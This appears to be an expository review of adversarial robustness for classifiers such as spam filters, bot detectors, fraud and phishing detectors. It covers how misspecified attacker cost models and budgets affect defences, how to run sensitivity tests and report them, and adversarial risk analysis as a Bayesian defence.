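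Comparing the cost-aware classifiers with one another avoids this problem. M6 was meant for schedule 2, but under schedule 4 it cost more to evade than any of the four classifiers trained for schedule 4. It was also more accurate and had fewer false positives than any of them. The two schedules are fairly similar, and both make low-cost features twice as expensive to change as negligible-cost ones. Schedule 2 makes medium- and high-cost features three times as expensive as negligible-cost ones, while schedule 4 makes medium-cost features twice as expensive and high-cost features impossible to change.

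How far the defender let features move mattered more than these differences. Among the classifiers trained for schedule 1, M1 was trained with the cheapest features moving by up to 8% of their range. It was 98.2% accurate, with an average evasion cost of 0.099. M5 was trained with four times as much movement in every category that could move. It was 93.9% accurate, with an average evasion cost of only 0.034, so preparing for a stronger adversary made it both less accurate and easier to evade.

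This is consistent with the earlier proof that low cost estimates are safe, because that proof applies to a finished classifier and doesn't show that training against a stronger adversary will produce a more robust one. A decision tree sorts examples by whether a feature is above or below some value. If the assumed adversary can push most examples across most of these values, the tree may have little left to learn from in training. The researchers recommend trying several limits and measuring the result.

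### The price of assuming too strong an adversary

Experiments on image classifiers give a more controlled measure of how much accuracy a defender gives up. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compare fast methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The budget is the most that each pixel can be changed, on a scale from 0 to 255. They trained classifiers with their own method for budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. As the budget rose, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.9% to 67.7%, and accuracy under attack fell from 66.9% to 27.1%.

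Each classifier appears to have faced an attack at its own training limit, so the last one faced a much stronger adversary than the first. Its lower accuracy therefore doesn't mean that stronger training made it less robust. The paper doesn't state the attack limit alongside these figures, but another of its experiments provides a check. The classifier trained for a limit of 8 was 62.7% accurate against attacks at 5 and 44.0% accurate against attacks at 9. A straight line between those points gives 48.7% at 8, almost exactly the 48.6% reported in the first experiment.

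The second experiment also shows how the classifier trained for a limit of 8 performs when the actual limit is different. The figures marked "about" are interpolated in the same way.

| True limit | Trained for the true limit: clean accuracy | Under attack | Trained for 8: clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.9% | 66.9% | 79.9% | about 66% |
| 8 | 79.9% | 48.6% | 79.9% | 48.6% |
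| 12 | 72.2% | 37.3% | 79.9% | about 32% |
| 16 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 79.9% | about 18% |

If the true limit is 4, a defender who trains for 8 loses eight points of clean accuracy and gains no robustness. If the true limit is 16, the same defender reports 48.6% accuracy under attack but gets about 18%. The reporting error is about 31 points, but the regret is only about 9, because even a classifier trained for 16 does badly against such a strong adversary. The defender's classifier also has 12 points more clean accuracy than the one trained for 16, which could easily outweigh the lost robustness if attacks are rare.

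Some of the older training methods failed outright at higher limits. MultiGrad, for example, was 43.3% accurate under attack when trained for a limit of 8, but 0% when trained for 16. Its clean accuracy was still 74.9%, so a defender who checked only that number would have missed the failure.

Training a classifier against large changes can also leave it vulnerable to small ones. The simplest training method alters each image in a single step of fixed size. A classifier trained this way for a limit of 8 was 91% accurate against single-step attacks of size 5, but only 38% accurate against attacks of size 3. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, and they avoid it by varying the size of the alterations. A fraud team could make the same mistake by training only on adversaries who use their whole budget. The classifier would never have seen attacks that use less, even though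 the team's assumed set of attacks includes them.

The simulated adversary may also be too good at finding evasions, even if its costs are right. Li and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The participants were much less successful than the automated attacks, and Li and colleagues conclude that such attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. Retraining a filter using a statistical model of how the participants behaved made it considerably more robust to the emails people had written. But the model came from the same experiment, so this result doesn't show how well it would predict other spammers. The model would also be a poor guide to adversaries who can automate their search.

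*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes a similar problem in strategic classification, which it calls over-defence. Real applicants may not change their features, even when it would be worthwhile, if they dislike the risk of losing the money they spend on the change or feel too far from being accepted. A lender that expects them to change will set the threshold too high even if it knows their costs exactly, just as it would if it had underestimated those costs.

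### Why the results differ

The studies tested errors of very different sizes. The exponential and quadratic spam costs rank every alteration in the same order, and the Twitter schedules differ mainly in how they treat the more expensive features. The home-loan defender trained for a budget of $10 when the adversary had $1,000, which at these prices allowed whole categories of changes that $10 could not buy. A defence that tolerates the smaller errors may still fail when the error is this large.

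The data also differ in how much the classifier can learn from features the adversary can't change. Kireev and colleagues' baselines let us compare this across their three datasets. The last column shows how much of the classifier's advantage over guessing disappears when the changeable features are blanked out.

| Data | All features | Changeable features blanked out | Guessing | Advantage lost |
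|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% | 1% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% | 27% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 69% |

For Twitter bots, the defender can blank out the features the adversary can change and ignore the prices, and Kireev and colleagues saw no point in testing other defences there. The home-loan defender has to rely on features that applicants can change, so a wrong estimate of their budget matters much more. Anyone evaluating a classifier can check in advance whether it works without the changeable features, because this requires only a list of what the adversary can change.

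Redundant information may also explain why some defences reduce accuracy so little. On handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that their retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images, and were sometimes better. Those images have 784 pixels, many of which carry overlapping information, whereas a classifier for card payments has fewer features that can substitute for the type of card.

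Unequal gains account for another part of the disagreement. In the spam and image experiments, every successful evasion counts the same, so a defence can't fail by protecting the wrong examples. A home-loan classifier trained against an adversary with a fixed budget treats a $50,000 application and a $1 million application alike, but a profit-seeking adversary will spend far more on the second. The classifier's average performance may therefore be a poor measure of the lender's losses.

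Finally, the studies measure different things. The Twitter study reports the average cost of evasion, which can rise because a few links have become very expensive to disguise while most remain cheap. The average therefore can't show whether a small error in the budget would let many more attacks through. Kireev and colleagues instead report how many attacks succeed at a given budget.

### Research since 2023

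Kireev and colleagues called for a better understanding of the effects of misspecification and for training methods that still protect the classifier when the cost model is wrong. Much of the research since then has been theoretical, including Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's results on wrong cost matrices. The closest thing to a field test is the Kenyan phone study, which compared surveyed and measured costs.

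Alhanouti and colleagues noted in 2026 that most research on strategic classification still assumes that the decision maker knows the costs. In their simulations of university admissions, a college that ignores its effect on future costs has the wrong cost model for the next period, even though it knows the current costs exactly. But it learns the new costs before it chooses its next classifier. A fraud team would rarely learn them that early, so the simulations may understate how much it would lose from a wrong cost model.

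The image experiments by Teymourian and colleagues directly test wrong budgets, although they were designed to compare training methods. They changed a single limit that applies to every pixel. Kireev and colleagues changed the budget and the objective, Li and colleagues changed the form of the cost function, and the Twitter study changed the costs of whole categories at once. None of them tested an error in the cost of a single action, which is probably the most common error for a defender who has estimated each action's cost separately.

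## Testing whether a conclusion survives other prices and budgets

None of the experiments so far changed the price of a single action, but a defender can run that test on their own classifier. It takes five steps:

1. For each malicious input that the classifier detects, find the cheapest evasion at the central prices.
2. Plot the share of these inputs that resist each budget.
3. Change the prices, singly and then together, and search for the cheapest evasions again each time.
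4. Test the classifier chosen under each plausible cost model against all the others, and put the results in a table.
5. Find the break-even prices, at which a conclusion changes, and compare them with the recorded ranges.

### Finding the cheapest evasion

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a route-finding problem. Each possible version of an input is a place on a map, and each change is a road whose length is the cost of that change. Because every change costs something, uniform-cost search, which Allagan and colleagues also use, can explore versions in order of their total cost from the original. The first version that gets past the classifier is the cheapest evasion.

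Kulynych and colleagues calculated that this search would take 36 years in the worst case, with four possible changes at each step and up to 30 steps. A* search saves time by adding a lower bound on the remaining cost to the cost so far. For a linear classifier, the bound is how far the score still has to move, divided by the most that one unit of budget can move it. In tests on a Twitter bot detector, A* explored up to 32 times fewer versions.

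Multiplying the bound by five made the search about a thousand times faster while guaranteeing an evasion that costs at most five times the minimum. In practice, the evasions almost always had the minimum cost, and none cost more than 1.2 times the minimum. But the bound depends on the prices, so if a price falls and the evaluator keeps the old bound, A* can miss the cheapest evasion.

Greedy search is even faster. Kireev and colleagues compared uniform-cost search with their greedy search, which makes whichever change moves the score furthest per dollar. In the median case, greedy search found an evasion at the minimum cost, but the average cost was 1.80 times the minimum, and a few evasions cost over 100 times the minimum. For TabNet, the average was only 1.03 times. Because greedy search attacked TabNet more effectively, it could make the other classifiers look more robust by comparison.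 An evaluator who relies on greedy search should also run exact search on a sample of inputs for each classifier.

### Resistance curves

The resistance curve shows the share of detected malicious inputs whose minimal evasion cost exceeds each budget:

S(B) = share of inputs with minimal evasion cost > B.

One curve covers every possible budget, and so also every error in the general level of prices.

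Kulynych and colleagues calculated the minimum dollar cost of evasion for 41 Twitter bots that their classifier had detected. They used the same prices for tweets and likes as the dollar schedule described earlier, and assumed that the adversary can only add activity. For 30% of the bots, evasion was impossible at any budget. For the rest, the minimum cost ranged from $0.02 to $281.60 and averaged $35.70. As the budget grows, the resistance curve therefore falls from near 100% to 30% and stays there.

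This average covers only successful evasions, as do the average attack profits in the home-loan experiments, so it is a poor basis for comparing classifiers. Reporting the whole curve is better, as is reporting a median that counts inputs with no evasion as having infinite cost.

Curves for different classifiers can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended image classifiers at a range of perturbation limits. When they measured perturbations by straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places as the limit varied.

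### A break-even price

In an invented example, two linear classifiers, P and Q, use the same two features. P gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and Q gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each malicious input has the same clean margin under both classifiers, meaning that its score has to move by the same amount to get through. The classifiers treat legitimate inputs equally well. The adversary has $4 to spend, and a one-unit change costs $2 in feature 1 and $8 in feature 2.

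As before, the adversary spends the whole budget on the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price:

- P's score can shift by 4 × max(0.2/2, 0.8/8) = 0.4 points.
- Q's score can shift by 4 × max(0.8/2, 0.2/8) = 1.6 points.

P looks safer, since moving its score by a point costs $10, compared with $2.50 for Q.

If feature 2 costs p dollars, the adversary can shift P's score by 3.2/p points through feature 2, and can still shift Q's by 1.6 points through feature 1. The two shifts are equal when p is $2, so the ranking reverses below that price. A defender who is confident that feature 2 costs at least $2.50, and that the other price is right, can choose P without knowing the exact value of p.

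An absolute target for the evasion rate has its own break-even price. Suppose the clean margins are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, so that 10% of attacks evade P and 40% evade Q. If the defender needs to keep evasions to 25% or less, P meets the target only while feature 2 costs at least $3.20. At $2.50, P is still better than Q but misses the target, because 32% of attacks evade it.

### The re-pricing mistake

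At the original prices, moving P's score by a point costs $10 through either feature, so the search might return an attack that changes only feature 1. Suppose the evaluator then tests a price of $1 for feature 2. Re-pricing the saved attack still gives $10 per point because it doesn't change feature 2, but a new search finds an attack through feature 2 at $1.25 per point. An evaluator who only re-prices the saved attack will report that 10% of attacks evade P, when the true figure is 80%.

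Recalculating an old attack's cost at new prices gives only an upper limit on the minimal evasion cost, so it can make a classifier look more robust than it is, but never less. Re-pricing is safe if all the prices change by the same factor, or if the only changes are price rises for actions that the attack doesn't use. In any other case, the evaluator has to search again for the lowest-cost attack.

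### Crossing assumed and true prices

The next table shows the share of attacks that evade the chosen classifier for three possible prices of feature 2.

| Assumed price | Classifier chosen | True price $8 | True price $3 | True price $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | P | 10% | 27% | 80% |
| $3 | P | 10% | 27% | 80% |
| $1 | Q | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The reported figure is the one where the assumed and true prices match. The reporting error is another figure in the same row minus the reported figure. The regret is a figure minus the lowest one in its column. A defender who assumes $8 when the true price is $1 has a reporting error of 70 points and a regret of 40. One who assumes $1 when the true price is $8 has no reporting error but a regret of 30 points. The defender would never notice this regret by comparing the forecast with the results.

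If the defender uses adversarial training, each row needs a classifier retrained for that cost model. It also helps to add rows for an undefended classifier and for one with the changeable features blanked out, since either might be the best available.

### Actions that happen once

For an action that the adversary takes at most once per attack, such as buying a payment card, two searches per input are enough to cover every price. One search forbids the action and finds the cheapest evasion without it, at a cost of A. The other makes the action free and finds the cost of the remaining changes, C. If the action costs p, then

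minimal evasion cost = min(A, C + p).

If A exceeds the budget B, the input can evade exactly when p is at most B − C. In the first section's example, fifty frauds could evade the card-reliant detector only with a new card. If they need no other change, C is zero, and with a budget of $10 they can all evade it when a card costs $10 or less. The ranking of the two detectors reverses at the same price.

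Two classifiers can rank the same at the lowest and highest prices in a range but reverse somewhere in between. Raising a price never increases the number of evasions of a fixed classifier, but the numbers for two classifiers can fall at different prices and cross more than once. The evaluator can catch every reversal by listing each input's break-even price and recounting the evasions at each one.

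The results change more smoothly when people can adjust features by small amounts. Kaur and colleagues show that with quadratic costs, the squared error of a fixed predictor changes continuously as individuals' costs move away from the assumed ones. Testing fairly widely spaced prices may then be enough.

### Varying several prices

Changing one price at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking of P and Q. Suppose feature 1 costs between $1 and $3 and feature 2 between $2.50 and $12. With feature 2 at $8, the ranking reverses only if feature 1 costs more than $8. With feature 1 at $2, it reverses only if feature 2 costs less than $2. Both break-even prices are outside the ranges, so the choice of P looks secure when each price is tested separately.

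But P is safer only when feature 1 is cheaper than feature 2. If feature 1 costs $3 and feature 2 costs $2.50, the adversary can shift P's score by 1.28 points and Q's by 1.07, so Q is safer. A change in the price of SIM cards won't affect the ranking if both features' prices are proportional to it, because multiplying both by the same factor never does. The evaluator should therefore vary linked prices together and unrelated ones separately.

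The evaluator rarely needs to test all 59,049 combinations of ten prices with three values each. For a claim about one fixed classifier, it is enough to test the lowest prices with the highest budget and the highest prices with the lowest budget, because the results for every other combination fall between those two.

A ranking needs a less obvious test. The evaluator should set low prices for the actions that work best against the leading classifier and high prices for those that work best against its rival. In the example, this means $2.50 for feature 2 and $3 for feature 1, which is the combination that reverses the ranking. (This shows that a reversal is possible, not how likely it is, which requires a probability distribution over the costs.)

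### A phishing study with sensitivity tests

The study by Allagan and colleagues illustrates much of this procedure. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features, of which 4,898 were phishing sites. They trained four ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted decision trees. The classifiers were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on unaltered test sites.

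They then used uniform-cost search to find the lowest-cost way to disguise each of 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had detected. On their time-based schedule, each step cost 1 unit for surface features, 3 for a middle group and 4 for infrastructure. The median minimal evasion cost was 2 units for every classifier, and no site was still detected at 18 units, the highest budget they tested. For three of the classifiers, they report that 22–28% of the sites were still detected at a budget of 2, and 2–3% at a budget of 4. The three most frequently changed features accounted for 82–96% of all changes, depending on the classifier.

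Allagan and colleagues explain these results with a "cost floor". Let c be the lowest price on the schedule. If a share α of the detected phishing sites can evade with a single change at price c, then at least that share has a minimal evasion cost of c or less. If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost cannot exceed c. They conclude that no classifier can do better without changing the features or the costs.

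The proposition is true by definition, but the conclusion goes too far. The share α depends on the classifier, and fewer sites might be able to evade with a single change if the classifier relied less on low-priced features. None of the four classifiers was trained to resist manipulation. The proposition also doesn't explain the median of 2, because the lowest price was 1 and only 31% of sites could evade at that price. It does apply to a version with only seven surface features, where 62% of sites could evade for 1 unit and the median was 1.

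The study also tested how the results depend on the costs. The table gives the figures for one of the boosted-tree classifiers with all 30 features.

| Change to the costs | Median minimal evasion cost | Top three features' share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 89% |
| Surface costs × 2 | 4 | 87% |
| Surface costs × 3 | 6 | 84% |
| Surface costs × 4 | 8 | 82% |
| Middle group of costs × 0.5 or × 2 | 2 | 89% |
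| Infrastructure costs × 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Infrastructure costs × 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Security certificate at 3 units per step instead of 1 | 2 | 84% |
| Every cost × a random factor from 0.8 to 1.2, 50 times | 2 | 88% |

Scaling the surface costs changes the median, but the three weakest features are still the site's links, its security certificate and the destination of its forms.

The fourfold increase is a demanding test because it raises the cost of a surface step to 4 units, as much as an infrastructure step and more than one in the middle group. Evasions still rely on the same three features even though these are no longer relatively cheap, so the classifier must give them a lot of influence. This is good evidence for fixing those features first, but it undermines the paper's claim that robustness depends on the economics of features rather than on the model.

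Halving infrastructure costs is a weaker test because it leaves them at 2 units per step, still twice the surface cost. A phisher who can buy an old domain with a good reputation might pay much less. To find the break-even price, the researchers would have to keep lowering infrastructure costs until different features became the weakest.

The random test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Allagan and colleagues say that it preserves the order of the costs, but a cost of 3 can rise to 3.6 while a cost of 4 falls to 3.2. The order of any one such pair reverses in about 4% of draws. They also report a median of exactly 2 in all 50 draws. Two surface steps could cost anything from 1.6 to 2.4 units, so the median should have varied at least slightly. Rounding to whole units would explain the constant median, but it would also hide real changes.

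A range of 20% is narrow for prices like these. In the earlier table of ranges, the highest plausible price for verifying an account was 12 times the lowest. Multiplying and dividing the central cost by three or ten would be a better test.

The price of a single feature can matter a great deal. With a smaller set of eight features, mostly infrastructure, nearly every evasion began by changing the security certificate. The median cost of evasion remained at 2 units, while accuracy fell to 87–90%. When a stricter cost schedule made it impossible to give a site fully legitimate infrastructure, 17–19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based classifiers, but all of them could still evade logistic regression. The median did not reflect this improvement, because it was still 2 among the sites that could evade.

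### When the search misses evasions

Allagan and colleagues' exact search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site, which was fast enough to repeat for each set of costs. Larger problems usually need approximate searches, which can badly distort the results.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults in *FraudBench*. Valid records must follow rules; for instance, the monthly instalment must match the loan amount, interest rate and term. When the researchers ignored these rules during the search and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they corrected the instalment after every step of the search, they found 2,071. This is much like the re-pricing mistake, because the discarded attacks came from a search under different rules.

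Zeng and colleagues then prevented the search from changing features outside an applicant's control, such as credit bureau records. The number of successful attacks it found rose to 2,832. An adversary with fewer options can't have more ways to succeed, so the previous search must have missed at least 761 valid attacks. Any evaluator can use this check. If raising a price, lowering the budget or removing an action increases the number of evasions found against a fixed classifier, the search is missing valid attacks.

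The evaluator can reduce the problem by running several searches and keeping the cheapest evasion found for each input. Scionis and colleagues did this with attacks on image classifiers. At a standard perturbation limit, one classifier was 20.3% accurate under AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, but 15.5% under their combination. With a different measure of distance, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average, so both AutoAttack and their combination are worth including. Their attacks need gradients and don't work on decision trees, but the evaluator can combine any set of searches in the same way.

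To save time, Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new classifier immediately if, at every perturbation limit, it looks weaker after a short attack than an existing one does after a long attack. More searching can only make the new classifier look worse. However, a better attack might also reveal weaknesses in the existing one. To prove that one classifier is more robust than another, the defender needs a lower bound on the cost of evading the more robust one and an upper bound on the cost of evading the other. Exact search provides both bounds, but an approximate attack provides only the upper one.

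### The price of finding an evasion

Minimal evasion cost leaves out what the adversary spends on finding the evasion. An adversary who can't inspect the classifier has to submit test inputs, known as queries, and the failures may lead to suspended accounts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give the total as

query cost = all queries × base price + flagged queries × extra price per flagged query.

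They recommend reporting the total number of queries and the number flagged separately, so that readers can apply their own prices. In a test on a commercial detector of explicit images, an existing attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and a stealthier version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The stealthier attack makes 86 more queries but has 93 fewer flagged, so it is cheaper when the extra price of a flagged query exceeds 92% of the base price per query.

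If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, the attacks need 25 and 12 accounts respectively. At the US average of $0.26 to verify an account, the accounts cost $6.50 and $3.12 per evasion. An adversary who can apply what they learn from one image to others would pay less per evasion.

Unflagged queries can also become expensive. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of a stealthy attack that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an account lasts for ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But if an account can post only 2,400 times a day and the adversary opens a new one each time it reaches that limit, the million unflagged queries need about 400 accounts. The adversary could instead wait until the next day, so the result depends on the deadline as well as the prices.

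The best way to search also depends on the price of a flagged query. To find the point between two images where the classifier's decision changes, an ordinary attack tests the midpoint, then repeats this on the half that contains the change. Salmani and colleagues test a point closer to the unflagged image, and move it closer still as flagged queries become more expensive. When a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the ordinary method costs about 2.5 times as much as theirs. An evaluator who changes the query prices therefore has to adapt the attack and run it again, rather than apply the new prices to the old query counts.

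### What a report should state

A reader should be able to replace the evaluator's prices with their own and see whether the conclusion still holds. For this, a report needs to state:

- **The cost model:** the actions available to the adversary, the dated price ranges, the range of budgets or gains, and which prices move together.
- **Performance without manipulation:** the false alarms and missed attacks for each classifier, at the thresholds used in the robustness tests. A classifier can look more robust simply because it flags more of everything.
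- **Resistance:** the full curve, the number of inputs behind it, and the share for which the search found no evasion, along with the highest budget searched.
- **The search:** the algorithm, whether it is exact, how many attempts produced invalid records, and whether the evaluator repeated it for each set of prices.
- **Queries:** the total number and the number flagged, if the adversary has to find evasions by trial and error.
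- **Sensitivity:** the table of assumed and true cost models, and the break-even price for each conclusion next to the plausible range for that price.

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the number of valid, successful attacks alongside measures of accuracy. They count any input whose predicted class changes as a success, but a fraud team should count only the frauds that get through.

If the plausible price range for feature 2 is $1.50 to $12, the summary for P and Q might read: "At a budget of $4 and our central prices, 10% of attacks evade P and 40% evade Q. P is the better choice only if feature 2 costs more than feature 1, which we price at $2. Our range for feature 2 extends below $2, so we need better evidence on its price before choosing."

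## Choosing a classifier by averaging over beliefs about the adversary

The defender couldn't choose between P and Q because the estimated price range for feature 2 extended below the break-even price. A defender who can't wait for better evidence can estimate how likely the low prices are. Suppose the defender assigns a probability of 60% to a price of $8, 30% to $3 and 10% to $1. At those prices, 10%, 27% and 80% of attacks evade P, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 27 + 0.1 × 80 ≈ 22%. The average for Q is 40%, so P is the better choice. Q would have the lower average only if the probability of a $1 price rose above about 38%, with the other two probabilities kept in the same ratio.

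The same beliefs can also improve the classifier. A defender who can estimate the probability that somebody altered a particular message can use it to help decide whether to block the message.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for making decisions against an intelligent opponent whose aims and circumstances are uncertain. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, compare it to asking for a raise, where an employee first works out what the boss values. The defender of a classifier does the following:

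1. Put a probability distribution on each of the adversary's gains, costs and beliefs.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Find the attack that would be best for an adversary with those values.
4. Repeat many times, and use the share of draws in which each attack comes out best as its probability.
5. Choose the action with the best average result against these attacks.

With this method, the defender needs only their own beliefs, which the adversary doesn't have to share. Standard game theory instead assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs.

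Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, such as whether a victim opens an email. The second is about the adversary's gains, beliefs and resources, which include the prices and budgets in a cost model. The third is about how the adversary makes decisions. A defender who is unsure whether fraudsters seek profit or just spend a fixed budget can give each possibility a probability and solve the problem for each.

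### From beliefs to a decision about one message

Naveiro and colleagues apply this method to spam. The filter receives a message x', but the sender may have started with a different message x. The defender therefore has to consider every x that could have become x', including x' itself.

Write p(x | spam) for how common x is among spam before any manipulation, which the defender estimates from clean training data. Write A(x → x') for the defender's probability that a spammer who starts with x will turn it into x'. The filter should block x' if

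H₁ × p(spam) × Σ A(x → x') p(x | spam) > H₂ × p(legitimate) × p(x' | legitimate),

where the sum covers all the possible originals, H₁ is the harm from delivering a spam message and H₂ is the harm from blocking a legitimate one. The right-hand side has no sum because Naveiro and colleagues assume that honest senders don't alter their messages.

Adversarial risk analysis allows A to take values between 0 and 1. An ordinary filter is the special case in which nobody alters anything, so A is 1 when x = x' and 0 otherwise. A defender who claims to know the spammer's payoffs and beliefs exactly also sets A to only 0 or 1, but uses 1 for the attacks that the theory predicts.

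To find those values, the defender solves the spammer's problem. The spammer chooses the attack a with the highest expected utility,

q(a) × u(blocked, a) + (1 − q(a)) × u(delivered, a),

where q(a) is the spammer's own estimate of the chance that the filter will block the altered message. The defender doesn't know any of these quantities, so each gets a distribution.

| Unknown | Distribution | Values in the main experiment |
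|---|---|---|
| Gain if delivered | Gamma | Mean 5, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Loss if blocked | Gamma | Mean 5, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Cost of each added word | Uniform | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Risk attitude, ρ | Uniform | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Spammer's estimate q(a) | Beta | Centred on the defender's own probability that the message is spam |

A gamma distribution never produces a negative amount, and the defender can specify it with a best guess and a spread. (The paper treats its second parameter as a rate in one place and a scale in another, so anyone reproducing the method should check that the mean comes out at 5.)

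The spammer's utility for an outcome is exp(ρ × (gain − cost)), with a loss counted as a negative gain. This describes a spammer who likes to gamble. With ρ at 0.5, an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 5 is worth as much as a certain gain of 3.6, although the average outcome is zero. A defender who expects cautious adversaries would need a different formula.

For each possible original, the defender draws a set of these values 1,000 times and records the best attack each time. If turning x into x' is best in 300 draws, A(x → x') is 0.3. With fewer draws, a possible attack might never come out best, so Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to every attack's count so that no probability is zero. The defender then puts the estimates into the blocking rule.

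### A suspicious message worked by hand

Suppose a filter checks 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate emails for two words, "prize" and "meeting". Before any manipulation, 2,000 of the spam emails contain only "prize" and 100 contain both words. Among the legitimate emails, 50 contain only "prize" and 500 contain both.

A message containing both words arrives. An ordinary filter compares 100 spam messages with 500 legitimate ones, estimates the probability of spam at 100/600 = 17%, and delivers the message.

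But a spammer might have added "meeting" to a message that contained only "prize". Suppose a delivered message is worth 10 cents to the spammer, who expects the filter to always block the original but deliver the altered version 60% of the time. Adding the word then brings in 6 cents on average, before subtracting the cost of adding it. For simplicity, this example assumes that the spammer is risk-neutral and loses only that cost if the filter blocks the message.

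The defender's low, central and high estimates of the cost are 2, 7 and 12 cents. Decision analysts often weight three such values at 30%, 40% and 30% if the true cost has a one-in-ten chance of being below the low value and the same chance of being above the high one.

| Cost of adding the word | Probability | Spammer's expected profit | Spammer adds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 30% | 4 cents | Yes |
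| 7 cents | 40% | −1 cent | No |
| 12 cents | 30% | −6 cents | No |

The defender should therefore expect 30% of the 2,000 messages, or 600, to arrive with the extra word. Adding the 100 that had both words from the start gives 700 spam messages with both words, against 500 legitimate ones. A message with both words has a 700/1,200, or about 58%, probability of being spam, so the filter should block it if letting spam through is as harmful as blocking a legitimate message.

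A defender who used only the central cost of 7 cents would have predicted no manipulation and delivered the message. Averaging the costs first and solving the spammer's problem once gives the same wrong answer, because the average cost is also 7 cents. The defender has to solve the problem for each cost and then average the results.

### The spam experiments

Naveiro and colleagues compared their method with naive Bayes, a standard spam filter that treats words as independent of one another within each class. They used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam, and recorded which of 54 words each email contained. For each of 100 random splits, they trained on 75% of the emails and tested on the rest. The simulated spammer could add one word to each message. In a later test that included two more collections, it could add two.

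| Emails | Words the spammer could add | Naive Bayes: accuracy | Spam delivered | Adversarial risk analysis: accuracy | Spam delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1 | 76.1% | 50.0% | 91.9% | 17.7% |
| Spambase | 2 | 72.4% | 60.1% | 90.4% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 2 | 53.4% | 100% | 82.4% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 2 | 80.0% | 100% | 95.8% | 5.7% |

In the one-word test, the new filter also blocked fewer legitimate emails, 1.9% instead of 6.8%. (The paper prints the second figure as 68.0%, which contradicts its accuracy figure.) The new filter still did better when the penalty for blocking a legitimate email was two, five or ten times as large.

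More surprisingly, the new filter did better on attacked emails than naive Bayes did on unaltered ones. Naveiro and colleagues explain that a spammer loses little by adding a word compared with the possible gain, so their model predicts that spammers will hardly ever leave a message unaltered. The filter therefore treats an email that looks like unaltered spam as probably legitimate and delivers it. This helps if spammers behave as predicted, but if many of them don't adapt, the filter will tend to deliver their messages too.

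The researchers also tested what happens when the defender is wrong about q, the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked. They compared their new filter with a game-theoretic one that treats q as known. When q was close to the assumed value, the two performed similarly, and giving q a wide distribution made the new filter worse. When q was often far from the assumed value, the new filter did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89%, or above 87% when the errors followed a different distribution from the one the defender had assumed.

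However, the experiments never tested a wrong cost or gain. In the main experiment, the true cost of a word was 0.5, the midpoint of the defender's range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the defender was almost certain of the gain. These ranges are far narrower than the ranges given earlier for real prices. A wrong cost could easily change the predictions. At a cost of 0.5, adding a word to a message with a 50% chance of delivery is worthwhile only if it raises the chance to at least 64%. If the cost were 1, the chance would have to reach 83%. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a defender can cope with uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs, but they don't show whether it can cope with uncertainty about prices.

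### Later Bayesian classifiers

The original method needs an estimate of how common each possible message is among spam, which many classifiers don't provide. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to any classifier that outputs class probabilities, and to more than two classes. When a file arrives, the adapted method simulates many files and the attacks on them, keeps the originals whose altered versions closely resemble the file received, and averages the classifier's predictions for those originals.

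They tested this on trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs, described by 76 features of which the adversary could change one. An ordinary classifier was 68% accurate without attacks and 52% accurate under attack, while the defended version was 66% accurate under attack. A cruder defence, which treated every file one change away as an equally likely original, was also only 52% accurate under attack, so the improvement came from modelling the adversary's aims. But the defender's distributions were again centred on the adversary's true values, and the adversary's only cost was the limit of one change.

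For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues move the simulation into training. They draw the strength of each attack and the number of steps at random, then train the network on the results. On handwritten digits, this protected better against two standard attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. Randomizing the strength may help by preventing the epsilon overfitting described earlier.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) models the adversary as a probability distribution over possible altered inputs, and shows that adversarial training and randomised smoothing are both limiting cases. Intuitively, adversarial training puts all the probability on the most damaging change. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an input, spreads the probability without regard to what the adversary wants.

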